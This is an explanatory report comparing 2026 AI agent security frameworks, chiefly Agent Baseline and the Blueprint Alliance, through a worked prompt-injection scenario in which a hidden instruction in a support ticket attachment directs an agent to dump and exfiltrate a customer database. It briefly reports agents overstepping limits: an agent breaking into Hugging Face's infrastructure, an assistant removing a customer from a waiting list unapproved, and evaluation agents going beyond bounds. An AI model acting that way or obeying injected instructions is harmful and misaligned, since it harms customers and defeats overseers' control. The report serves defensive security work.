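# Shared architectures and competing frameworks in AI agent security standards

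## AI agents, security controls and the kinds of standard

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and takes actions through tools, accounts and other software. A chatbot asked about an unpaid invoice replies with text, while an agent can look up the invoice, write to the customer and close the case, working out the steps as it goes. Since 2024, and especially in 2026, groups of companies have published rival documents on how to secure agents. It is still unclear whether agents will be safer if the industry agrees on one design or if several compete. Similar questions arose earlier with encryption, Wi-Fi and payment cards.

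AI agents differ from other AI systems in their ability to act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance, makes a similar distinction. Its project on agent identity excludes systems that consist only of a language model and systems that only fetch documents to help a model answer, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*.

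Computer security developed around human users and fixed programs. An employee proves who she is at login and receives the permissions for her job. A conventional program follows its code, so its owner can list in advance every database it reads and every server it contacts. Identity systems therefore make their decisions at login, assuming that identities are "known, bounded, and relatively stable", in the words of Computer Weekly's *A new frontier*.

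In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that the code of a conventional distributed system fixes which component calls which, while an agent chooses its sequence of calls as it runs, based on text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read. Two runs of the same task may therefore access different data and send it to different services, and permission for one route may not cover the other. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, drew attention to a small case that did not require an attacker. An AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and, in the process, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

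AI agents also make violations harder to detect. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) observes that older architectures treat a departure from expected behaviour as a possible violation, but an agent's behaviour is hard to predict. Identity-based permissions also don't help much against an agent that opens a file it is allowed to open and then passes the contents to the wrong tool.

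Mixing instructions and data also makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the text as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. He advises designers to assume that attackers can mislead the model, and to surround it with limits that do not depend on a model's judgement.

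There is less agreement on how well existing security controls work for agents. The networking paper finds static policies and fixed trust boundaries insufficient. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, instead emphasizes that many early deployments repeat decades-old mistakes. People give agents their own passwords, keys that stay valid for months, or far wider access than the task needs. Good standards already exist for addressing these mistakes, such as OAuth, which lets a program obtain limited access without the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives a piece of software an identity that other systems can verify. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because narrow, short-lived credentials limit what a hijacked agent can access but do little to control what it does with that access.

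### A support ticket with a hidden instruction

Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes a simple attack in *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026). A customer-support agent receives a ticket whose attachment contains a hidden instruction to query the customer database and send the results to an outside address. The agent can read tickets, query internal systems and connect to the internet, so it already has all the access the attacker needs. Six controls could prevent the data loss if the company running the agent has put them in place.

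One security control is to give the agent its own identity. If the agent runs under an employee's login, it has all her rights in the database, and the log records its actions as hers. An agent with its own identity can have fewer rights, and investigators can tell its actions from those of the staff.

Those rights are the next obstacle. In Docker's version, the agent receives short-lived authority tied to the support task, the permitted records and the allowed action. It can query the record of the customer who opened the ticket, but not the whole customer table. David C reports a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. A stranger who sends an attachment may not query the database, so an agent that has opened the attachment may not either. This would stop the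 attack, but the support agent could no longer look up the account it is reading about. In 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third among the risks of language-model applications. The term covers tools, credentials and access beyond what the job requires. According to Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, 6,639 recorded incidents determined a quarter of that ranking and practitioners' opinion the rest.

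An agent acts through tool calls, messages that ask other software to do something. A checkpoint between the agent and that software can compare each call with a policy written in ordinary code. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, describes a support agent that relies on permission decisions made once, at start-up. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component can then reach account-management functions that should require a fresh check every time, and can move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A person could approve the calls instead, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which users who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

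If all of this fails and the agent has the customer records, a rule that blocks outgoing traffic to unapproved destinations will still stop it from sending them to the outside address, even if no one has recognised the instruction as malicious. The rule would not help if the attacker had asked for the data in the reply to the ticket, because that is an approved channel.

Monitoring can connect an unusual query with a blocked request. Docker recommends recording both under one identifier for the run, so that nobody has to piece events together later from separate logs. David C notes that failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. The Australian guidance adds that agents should have no write access to logs.

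The last step is shutdown. Besides ending the program, the company has to revoke the agent's credentials, preserve the evidence, work out which records the agent accessed during the run, and track down whatever the agent started. Zhou and Zhang note that a helper agent can keep running after the agent that launched it has changed its plan, and that delayed actions can still take place after their approvals are no longer valid.

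Docker offers this as a worked scenario, not as a test, and it sells products for some of the steps. It gives no figures for its claim that most teams already run three or four such controls, which then fail to connect. The claim is plausible, though, because the identity system, the database, the agent platform and the network filter often come from different suppliers, and their products connect only if somebody has written down how. SC Media's *Okta* reports that Eric Kelleher, the president of the identity company Okta, made a similar point to reporters in September 2026, when he said security would take collaboration "at every part of the stack".

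### What the documents contain

In this report, a framework is any published document that sets out how organisations should secure agents. Most frameworks consist of controls. A control is a specific measure, such as the support agent's short-lived credential, that prevents, detects or limits harm. NIST's public glossary defines a *security control* as "a safeguard or countermeasure prescribed for an information system or an organization".

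A control catalogue lists controls or outcomes without specifying how the parts of a system connect. Agent Baseline, which Docker wrote with the security companies Snyk and Keycard and released as a draft on 30 July 2026, has 35 controls under six outcomes: discover, constrain, authorize, observe, validate and respond. A reference architecture names the components of a secure system and specifies what each does and how they connect. For the support desk, it might place a policy checkpoint between the agent and the database, have the checkpoint take the agent's identity from a central registry, and send every refusal to a monitoring system. The Blueprint Alliance, a group of twelve companies including Okta, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, presents its document as an "open, multi-vendor reference architecture" in Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance* (2026). What a document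 is called doesn't reliably show which kind it is, since Docker also calls Agent Baseline a blueprint and invites comments on its "architecture".

A protocol is a set of exact rules for the messages that two systems exchange. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how agents reach tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) governs how agents talk to each other. Zhou and Zhang note that both standardise how the endpoints authenticate and the broad scope of what they may request. Other mechanisms handle finer decisions, such as whether this agent may read this customer's record for this ticket.

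Protocols tend to leave options open, and a profile removes some of them for a particular use. The Shared Signals Framework gives security products a general way to notify one another of events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile narrows it to changes that affect live access, such as a revoked session. An identity system that cuts off the support agent could use the profile to notify the database and the ticket system at once, in a format both can read. SC Media lists the framework and the profile among the open standards that Blueprint Alliance members have committed to.

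A conformance test checks whether a product does what a specification says, and anyone can repeat it. MCP has a suite of these tests for its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build MCP into their products. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets a pass rate of 100% for the top tier and 80% for the next, excluding experimental features and disputed tests. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, a proposal for keeping the suite in step with the specification, explains that the tests are needed because each team translates the English specification into code, and the tests sometimes reveal that two supposedly compliant SDKs disagree. A perfect score is evidence that an SDK handles the protocol correctly, but not that it protects against prompt injection, since the support agent's query for the whole customer table could be a correct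 protocol message.

Certification adds an outside assessor, who states that an organisation or product meets a specification. MCP's tiers are not certification, because the project's own working group assigns them. An independent auditor would be certifying the support desk if they examined it against Agent Baseline's 35 controls and signed the result.

### Who writes them

The Blueprint Alliance is a consortium, a group of organisations, mostly companies, that writes specifications under its own membership rules. Consortia differ in age and in how they work. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes the foundation as a non-profit international standardisation organisation that has looked after identity standards for nearly two decades, whereas Okta announced the Blueprint Alliance only in September 2026.

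Formal standards bodies follow established procedures rather than ones a group of vendors wrote for a particular project. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on drafts. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has companies among its members, and the European Union officially recognizes it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has no formal membership; individuals debate on open mailing lists until they reach rough consensus. Formal work relevant to agents includes ETSI's TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general. David C aligned his advice on prompt injection with this standard.

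Government institutes mostly publish guidance that private companies may ignore. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) requested views on questions as basic as what the core characteristics of agentic architectures are, and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October NIST published ten design principles for agent identity, conceding that standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to do so.) NIST also plans a practice guide with example systems from its laboratory, and it passes what it learns to the standards bodies. National security agencies also issue guidance. CISA (2026), the US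 civilian cyber security agency, announced the document with the support-agent scenario on 1 May, on behalf of six agencies in five countries.

### One architecture or several

Across all organisations that run AI agents, including those with little or no security staff, would attackers succeed less often, and do less damage when they succeed, if everyone followed one shared architecture or if several frameworks competed for adoption? The answer could well differ between protocols and control catalogues, because a protocol is useful only if both ends share it, while a company can follow a control catalogue on its own.

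"Competition" has four meanings, and a market can have competition in one sense but not in another. At the conference where Okta unveiled the Blueprint Alliance, its executives called for common standards while, as SC Media remarked, many security vendors still claimed to have the one solution. Companies can share the text of a standard and still compete for customers.

Rival designs can compete before anyone has to choose between them. For example, researchers have proposed several ways of restricting an agent's tool calls by policy. Progent lets the user's prompts drive changes to the policy, while Conseca uses a more structured arrangement of two agents. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) finds such systems difficult to compare because they lack a common formal basis. If a design loses at this stage, its inventors lose some work, but few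 organisations will have built anything on it.

Once rival standards are in use, the support desk's ticket system and its database may follow different protocols. Somebody then has to write a translator between them, which gives attackers another target. Competing catalogues do less harm of this kind because a company can satisfy two at once with some extra paperwork. Docker helped write Agent Baseline and is also a founding member of the Blueprint Alliance.

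Products can also compete under a single standard. Programmers who build MCP servers in Go have two competing frameworks, the MCP project's official kit and an independent one, according to the documentation of *mcpharness*, a tool for testing both. A flaw in MCP itself would affect users of both frameworks, while a bug in one framework's code may not exist in the other.

Finally, auditors can compete to certify organisations against the same standard. If two firms offer to assess the support desk, the company under assessment chooses one and pays it, and the people whose records are in the database have no say. The company may prefer the auditor more likely to let it pass, whereas a buyer choosing between rival products has some reason to want the more secure one. The success of competition among encryption algorithms, for example, is therefore not evidence that competition among auditors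 protects anyone.

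## The agent security frameworks published by the end of 2026

Most of the current frameworks for agent security appeared between July and November 2026, although two of the bodies involved started earlier. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), founded in 2024, sponsors research, shares security practices and builds open-source tools. SC Media counts more than 50 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OWASP, the non-profit that ranks the risks of language-model applications, has had a top ten for agents since December 2025. The list opens with goal hijack, in which an attacker changes an agent's goal, often by prompt injection. It includes advice on each risk and can help a security team decide what to deal with first, but it is not a design for a whole system.

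### The documents of 2026

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with 36 other founding members, including Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and the Linux Foundation. Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, connects the launch with an incident OpenAI had disclosed days before, in which an autonomous agent broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's defenders found that the guardrails on leading American models got in the way of their work. They analysed more than 17,000 actions with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights that they ran on their own machines. NVIDIA concluded that defenders need open models and tools they can control, which the alliance aims to build and share. In early August the alliance had announced no reference architecture or release schedule,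 according to Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

The alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would give organisations a confidential channel for reporting security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports and send out notifications. The Linux Foundation released SAFE for comment on 4 August. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The company with the support desk would use SAFE after an attack to report what the hidden instruction had done, as SAFE is not a list of controls.

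Docker, Snyk and Keycard released the draft of Agent Baseline three days after NVIDIA's launch. In *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, Familusi, Manning and colleagues argue that existing threat lists and risk frameworks describe what can go wrong, but not which capabilities a company needs or how to judge whether the products it has bought work together. Of their 35 controls, nine concern authorization, seven discovery, six observation, five response, four constraining agents and four validating them. Each control is labeled by what it does, and only eight are labeled "enforcement", such as the rule that a helper agent may never receive more authority than the agent that called it. The others keep records, collect evidence, detect, decide, test or respond.

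Keycard's *Agent Baseline* applies the six outcomes to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that involved agents doing cybersecurity evaluations. It traces both to the same failure, in which each agent had an objective but the systems around it did not enforce limits on how far it could go. This illustrates the framework but doesn't test it, because Keycard, one of the framework's three publishers, chose the cases afterwards and worked from partial public accounts. At least one reader of the draft also had trouble putting it into practice, saying at a Black Hat security conference panel, roughly, that it was right but she still didn't know what to do on Monday (Huszcza, 2026, *The Agent Baseline*).

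The draft was open for comment until 30 September. The project followed it on 13 October with a reference architecture for software factories, in which agents turn tickets and specifications into tested code. Agent Baseline's *The Secure Software Factory* (2026) places four boundaries around each agent: a sandbox where its code runs, a proxy that controls its network traffic, a check on the software components it can use, and an authorization service that determines what it may do. For example, an agent investigating a fault might have permission to read one service's logs for the last hour. If it requests another service's logs, the proxy blocks the request until the authorization service approves it. The boundaries stay the same whether a developer, a fixed workflow or another agent chooses the next step.

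ServiceNow, which sells software for companies' internal workflows, announced its Control Tower Alliance on 28 October with eleven founding members. Partners connect their products to ServiceNow's Super Intelligence Control Tower, a central console for finding and governing a company's AI systems. ServiceNow says it qualifies, certifies and tests each product before listing it, and will sell some of them itself. The alliance is therefore a partner programme for one vendor's product, although the announcement also mentions shared standards for agent identity. Two weeks earlier, ServiceNow (2026) had introduced AI Passport, a signed credential that records what an agent may do and that other software can check while the agent runs. ServiceNow says the credentials use open specifications and that other vendors' products can issue and verify them.

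On 21 October, NVIDIA published a reference architecture for OpenShell, its software for enforcing limits on running agents (NVIDIA, *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity*). On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity as part of its agent standards initiative. Microsoft followed in November with an AI Transparency Initiative.

| Framework | Date | Who is behind it | Kind of document | Status |
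|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | 2024 | More than 50 sponsors | Research, guidance and open-source tools | Continuing |
| OWASP top ten for agents | December 2025 | OWASP | Ranked list of risks | Published |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 27 July 2026 | NVIDIA and partners, more than 120 by August | Open tools for defenders | No reference architecture as of early August |
| Agent Baseline | 30 July 2026 | Docker, Snyk, Keycard | Control catalogue | Draft, open for comment until 30 September |
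| SAFE | 4 August 2026 | Working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance | Guidelines for reporting incidents | Released for comment |
| The Blueprint | 22 September 2026 | Okta and eleven other companies | Reference architecture | Published, interoperability tests continuing |
| Secure Software Factory | 13 October 2026 | Agent Baseline project | Reference architecture for coding agents | Version 1, open for comment |
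| OpenShell reference architecture | 21 October 2026 | NVIDIA | Reference architecture for one product | Published |
| Agent identity principles | 27 October 2026 | NIST | Design principles | Published |
| Control Tower Alliance | 28 October 2026 | ServiceNow and eleven partners | Partner programme with product certification | Launched |

### The Blueprint in detail

The Blueprint began as Okta's own document. In March 2026, Okta (2026) announced a "blueprint for the secure agentic enterprise" with three questions: where a company's agents are, what they can connect to, and what they can do. The company presented its product Okta for AI Agents as the "first and best implementation". In September, the Blueprint Alliance turned this into a reference architecture under the names of twelve founders. Okta lists them as itself, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, CrowdStrike, Databricks, Docker,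 Lovable, Proofpoint, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Wiz and Zscaler. Matt Immler, a regional security chief at Okta, told SC Media that the idea went back about a year, to a working group on identity standards where companies realised they "didn't speak the same language".

Blueprint Alliance's *Governing agentic execution* (2026) has four parts, each with a question as its title. Under "Where are my agents?", security teams search cloud accounts, network traffic, laptops, browsers and mail for agents, including those that employees use without permission. They check these agents for known vulnerabilities, stored passwords and bad settings. Approved agents go into the agent directory, which records each one's cryptographic identity, the person or team responsible for it, its risk level, and whether it is active, suspended or retired. The directory also separates agents that act for a particular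 employee, within that employee's permissions, from agents that work unattended. A hosted agent may not request access to any company system until it has an entry, and the alliance allows no exceptions for pilots or internal tools. The directory excludes agents on an employee's own computer and short-lived helpers that inherit their limits from the agent that launched them, and the alliance relies on isolation for both.

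The part called "What can they do?" deals with permissions, which range from broad (connecting to the customer database) to narrow (reading particular rows). When one agent launches another, the helper can use only the permissions that both it and whoever delegated the work have. Suppose the support agent may read customer records and update tickets, and a helper may read customer records and send email. While working for the support agent, the helper can only read customer records. This rule guards against the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights tricks a program with many rights into acting for them. Some actions need approval even if the agent has permission. The alliance's example is a purchase or booking above $1,000.

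Under "What are they doing?", the Blueprint puts five kinds of gateways, or checkpoints, in the path of the agent's traffic. One handles calls to the language model, another handles MCP traffic, and a security gateway inspects content for malicious instructions and sensitive data. An agent gateway attaches the agent's identity to each request and adds short-lived credentials at the moment of the call, so the agent never holds a password or key. An API gateway in front of the target service repeats the authorization check instead of relying on the earlier gateways. A single misconfigured gateway therefore need not expose the database, but the company has more policies to keep consistent. Monitoring software also builds a profile of each agent's normal behavior and compares the agent's planned tool calls with the ones it makes.

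"How do I respond?" covers containment and recovery. The system that detects a problem publishes a kill-switch event, and subscribing systems act on it and report back. Responders choose the least disruptive measure that fits the risk. They can slow the agent down, revoke its tokens, cut its network connections or suspend it. They kill the process only as a last resort because that destroys the contents of memory, which investigators may need. Before the agent can return, its owner or the security team must document the root cause. Staff then verify its identity, code and configuration again in a fresh environment and restore its access in stages, for example reading before writing. One incident record covers the whole sequence.

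The design has six principles. Every hosted agent has its own identity. Agents get access only for the duration of a task. Staff can trace delegated work back to the person or process that authorized it. Software isolates and monitors agents while they run, containment is instant and reversible, and governance adapts as fast as AI does. The alliance concedes that companies can't fully follow all of these principles yet. It calls both purely task-based access and tracing delegation through several agents aspirational. It expects working systems to combine short-lived grants with some baseline permissions, and says most organisations still need manual approval during recovery. It also warns that a kill switch gives "a false sense of security" if the platform running the agent cannot pause it without disturbing other work. Five weeks after the launch, Okta's chief product officer Ely Kahn still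 described open standards for a cross-platform kill switch as a goal, in a comment that ServiceNow published with its own announcement.

The founders are testing their products against MCP, the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) and HTTP Message Signatures, all developed outside the alliance. OCSF gives security logs a common format, and HTTP Message Signatures let a service verify who sent a web request and that nobody altered the signed parts. For agents from companies that share no directory, the alliance points to standards such as OAuth Token Exchange, which lets a program swap one access token for another while preserving the record of who delegated the work. Sandeep Kumbhat, a field technology chief at Okta, told SC Media that "nothing proprietary gets built". The alliance has promised to publish interoperability results as its members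 complete the tests. Its document also contains five worked scenarios, which it describes as composites, not evidence of deployed outcomes.

All this takes staff. The alliance typically assigns gateways and monitoring to security engineers, the directory and access policies to the identity team, response to the security operations centre, and isolation to platform engineers. It expects large consulting and integration firms to help install and run the systems. It writes for heads of security and technology and their architects, although one of its two strategic advisers is a charity, World Central Kitchen. An organisation with a single IT employee has none of these teams and might get more from the alliance's advice on where to begin, which is to collect logs in one place, find the agents, register them, and only then write detailed policies. This advice is also a better answer to the question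 at Black Hat than Agent Baseline's list of controls.

### The support ticket under both frameworks

Docker has applied Agent Baseline to the support ticket with the hidden instruction. The Blueprint Alliance has not used that case, but one of its scenarios also involves a support agent, and its document covers every stage of the attack.

Both frameworks require work before the ticket arrives. Agent Baseline calls for a registry entry with the support agent's owner, purpose and risk level, and maps of its components and the data it can reach. The Blueprint's directory holds similar information, but a separate risk inventory lists vulnerabilities and software dependencies. Agent Baseline lets security staff set a risk threshold below which an agent may go unregistered, but an unregistered agent receives no brokered credentials or approved connections. The Blueprint's exemptions depend instead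 on where the agent runs. If a support worker ran the agent on her own laptop, Agent Baseline would probably still require registration because of the customer data. The Blueprint would leave the agent out of the directory and rely on controls on the laptop.

Someone applying Agent Baseline would then find a problem with the support agent's design, because it combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. This "lethal trifecta" is the paper's example of a dangerous combination of capabilities, which control CON-02 requires the company to remove or constrain. CON-01 also blocks deployment until the exact release has validation evidence. The Blueprint provides for continuous attack tests but doesn't require the agent to pass them before release. It also covers detecting dangerous combinations, but mainly in events during a run, such as a prompt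 injection followed by an attempt to send out financial data.

The Blueprint classes ticketing systems as untrusted, and when the ticket arrives, its security gateway scans the content for malicious instructions before the agent reads it. None of Agent Baseline's 35 controls requires such a filter. Familusi and colleagues put their boundaries outside the model, for the same reason as David C, and add that an agent can write code that turns a malicious instruction into behaviour "no input filter ever saw". The gateway is therefore an additional layer, and a company that relied on it alone would be exposed to any malicious wording it missed.

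The frameworks differ most clearly on the customer database query. Familusi and colleagues want separate authority for each material action and advise against letting an agent use standing permissions directly, "even narrow ones". The support agent would receive short-lived authority to read the records the ticket requires. In the Blueprint Alliance's scenario, the support agent has broad read access to a customer data platform. The policy engine intervenes when the agent tries to issue a refund, because the agent has moved from reading data to making a transaction. A person must approve the refund, and the extra permission covers only that order.

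The hidden instruction, however, involves only a lookup, so an agent with the access in that scenario could read the whole customer table without triggering the approval. Elsewhere, the Blueprint includes row-level permissions and checks for excessive retrieval that could prevent this, but the company would have to set them up. A reader could therefore follow the Blueprint's example and fail to block the most important step of this attack.

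Both frameworks limit where the data can go. Agent Baseline denies all outgoing traffic by default and allows only the destinations in a profile for that kind of work. It also covers indirect routes such as DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, which attackers can use to smuggle data out. The Blueprint restricts agents to authorised address ranges and scans their output for confidential material. Its rules on data use also depend on the recipient. The output scans and recipient rules matter if the attacker asks for the data in the reply to the ticket, because network rules don't block that reply. Agent Baseline has controls for detecting permitted but harmful actions and for checking results, but the check happens before the reply goes out only if the company treats the reply as high-impact or irreversible. A careful company would do so, since it can't take back a reply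 that a stranger has read.

The Blueprint and Agent Baseline prescribe nearly the same records. Both require every event in a run to carry a shared identifier and the evidence to survive tampering by a compromised agent. The Blueprint names OCSF as a possible format, whereas Agent Baseline describes what each system's records must contain and leaves the format open.

They also agree that responses should be graded, but they differ on the intermediate steps. When Agent Baseline's controls block the support agent, they return the reason and an approved way forward, such as requesting more authority with a justification. This helps an agent that has strayed by accident. A hijacked agent could use the explanation to write a more convincing request, although someone independent would still have to approve actions above its threshold. Familusi and colleagues treat an agent that ignores its denials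 as a reason to escalate. In the Blueprint's scenario, an unusual number of calls and the signature of a prompt injection together cross a risk threshold. Software then revokes the agent's tokens, cuts its network connections and suspends it without waiting for a person.

After the agent stops, each framework covers something the other does not. Agent Baseline requires a fallback for essential work, so in Docker's version staff keep handling essential tickets by hand. The Blueprint has no equivalent, and a company that followed it alone might find out during an incident that nobody remembers how to process a ticket. The Blueprint does have a procedure for returning the support agent to service, while Agent Baseline has no separate control for this.

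### Members, absentees and neutrality

Many companies besides Docker belong to several of these groups. At least six of the Blueprint's twelve founders are in NVIDIA's alliance. CrowdStrike, Databricks, Salesforce and ServiceNow joined at its launch, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* also lists Wiz and Zscaler. It lists Snyk too, another of the companies behind Agent Baseline. Okta and Amazon Web Services, which founded the Blueprint with ServiceNow, are also founding members of ServiceNow's own alliance. Google and Amazon sponsor CoSAI and take part in the Blueprint through their cloud businesses. Google also owns Wiz, so two of the Blueprint's founders have the same parent. Given this overlap, joining a group probably doesn't commit a company to that group's design.

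Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the Blueprint's founders. All three sponsor CoSAI, and Microsoft was a founding member of NVIDIA's alliance. At Okta's conference in September, Okta president Eric Kelleher hinted that at least one developer of leading AI models might join the Blueprint soon, according to SC Media. No reports of new members had appeared by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic became founding members of ServiceNow's alliance in October.

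These absences matter most for containment. The Blueprint Alliance points out that a kill switch needs support from the platform the agent runs on. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Databricks, Salesforce and ServiceNow can build this support into their own platforms, but they can't provide it for agents that run on Microsoft's platform or for coding agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could still revoke those agents' access to other systems.

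The founders of both groups stress neutrality. Docker describes Agent Baseline as "vendor-neutral". Agentpedia (2026), a third-party guide, reports that the project also discloses its commercial interests and rejects claims that a company is "Agent Baseline compliant". Kumbhat told SC Media that Okta was "big on neutrality" and that nobody else was taking the initiative. The second claim is hard to accept, because CoSAI had existed since 2024 and Docker, an Okta partner, had released Agent Baseline less than two months before.

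The evidence for Okta's neutrality is mixed. The Blueprint relies on published protocols that any company can use, and no other document in the table is as open about which of its own goals are still out of reach. But Campus Technology's *Industry Alliance Targets Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) describes the group as a vendor coalition built on an Okta-developed blueprint, and Okta was the only identity provider among the founders. Microsoft, whose Entra ID is Okta's biggest competitor, was absent, which left Okta as the obvious supplier for an architecture whose first principle concerns identity. One of the scenarios uses Cross App Access, an OAuth extension that Okta launched in 2025 and that the industry is adopting slowly, according to SC Media. None of this shows that the Blueprint favours Okta's products on technical grounds, and a company could build the directory with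 another supplier.

### Where the frameworks compete

Most of the documents serve different purposes. OWASP ranks risks, SAFE would collect incident reports, NIST sets out principles for identity, and NVIDIA's alliance develops open tools. A company could use all of them at once. The Blueprint Alliance presents its architecture as a complement to work on model security and the software supply chain, because it focuses on agents already in operation.

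Agent Baseline and the Blueprint are closer to being rivals, since both cover everything from finding agents to shutting them down, and both target large companies. In the support-ticket example, though, neither forbids anything the other requires, so a company could adopt the stricter rule at each stage. It would use Agent Baseline's per-action authority for the database query, the Blueprint's content scanning for the attachment and reply, and both sets of rules for what happens after shutdown. Somebody would have to compare the two documents line by line, which a small organisation is unlikely to do. It may well choose one and miss what only the other covers.

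Three overlapping reference architectures, the Blueprint, the Secure Software Factory and NVIDIA's design for OpenShell, appeared within a month of each other. The Secure Software Factory is for agents that write code, and OpenShell is one product that restricts agents as they run, so both could fit inside a larger architecture such as the Blueprint. Software developers would still have to decide whose identity system issues an agent's credentials and whose policy applies when two checkpoints disagree.

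Vendors compete most strongly over which product keeps the official record of a company's agents. Okta for AI Agents registers agents and can revoke their access. ServiceNow's Control Tower also discovers and governs agents, and it issues their AI Passports. Each vendor has good reason to want other products to consult its own record, even though both belong to both alliances. An agent that Okta has suspended might still hold a valid passport unless the two systems are connected. Okta and ServiceNow are working on a connection in which, according to Kahn, ServiceNow decides when to contain an agent and Okta blocks its requests for new tokens.

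## What makes one control better than another

The Blueprint has a gateway that scans an attachment before the support agent reads it, but Agent Baseline requires no such scan. How much a company loses by going without one depends on how well these scanners work, and neither framework gives figures for that. "Better" can mean four things here, and each can be measured.

Strength is how well a control holds up against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Coverage is the share of known threats that a framework addresses. Checkability is whether someone other than the seller can verify that a control is in place and works. Adoption is how many organisations run the control.

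Controls for the support desk agent differ in how well they stop attacks, how easy they are to check and how much work they take to set up. The company could add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore commands in attachments. This takes a minute and an auditor can easily confirm it, but attackers get past such sentences without much trouble. The rule that blocks traffic to unapproved addresses is stronger, and the company can check it by having the agent try to connect to one, but an attacker can still use the reply to the ticket. Software that tracks where each piece of data came from, and refuses tool calls influenced by a stranger's text, could close that route as well. But someone has to write a policy for every tool the agent uses, and many companies employ nobody who could.

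Whole frameworks can be just as uneven. A framework that lists a risk at every stage of the attack does well on coverage, even if none of its measures would have stopped the customer table from being stolen.

### Coverage in sixteen frameworks

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. They submitted the study in March 2026 in response to a request for information that NIST had published in the Federal Register (2026) two months earlier. For each threat, a framework received 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, or 3 for direct and specific mitigation. Scores of 2 and 3 count as coverage.

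| Framework | Threats covered (of 193) | Covered directly and specifically |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 126 (65.3%) | 28 |
| Generative AI toolkit, US Department of Defense | 120 (62.2%) | 9 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model with matching defences | 120 (62.2%) | 6 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques | 102 (52.8%) | 19 |
| Accountability framework, US Government Accountability Office | 79 (40.9%) | 0 |
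| Guidelines of the US Defense Innovation Unit | 12 (6.2%) | 0 |
| All 16 frameworks together | 188 (97.4%) | At least 28 |

OWASP's initiative, a set of five documents that includes its top ten for agents, ranked first in the study. Agent Baseline and the Blueprint appeared after the study, so neither has a score.

Nguyen and colleagues list five threats with no coverage from any of the 16 frameworks. Their scale has no zero, so "no coverage" means that every framework scored 1 on that threat. At least one framework scored 2 or higher on each of the other 188. A company that followed OWASP alone would leave 67 threats uncovered, while one that managed to follow all 16 frameworks would leave five. Those five are not very alarming, since three concern particular planning algorithms and one is a leftover category of "other" trust risks, which a framework could hardly address by name.

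The gap between 126 and 188 is a reason to combine the frameworks' contents, which a single merged catalogue could do, rather than a reason to have several frameworks. The 188 also includes a lot of thin guidance. Nguyen and colleagues credit the Government Accountability Office's framework with covering two threats in five, although they say it contains no specific technical controls. Its score comes from general requirements such as human supervision and traceability, and a company could satisfy all of them and still lose its customer table to the hidden instruction.

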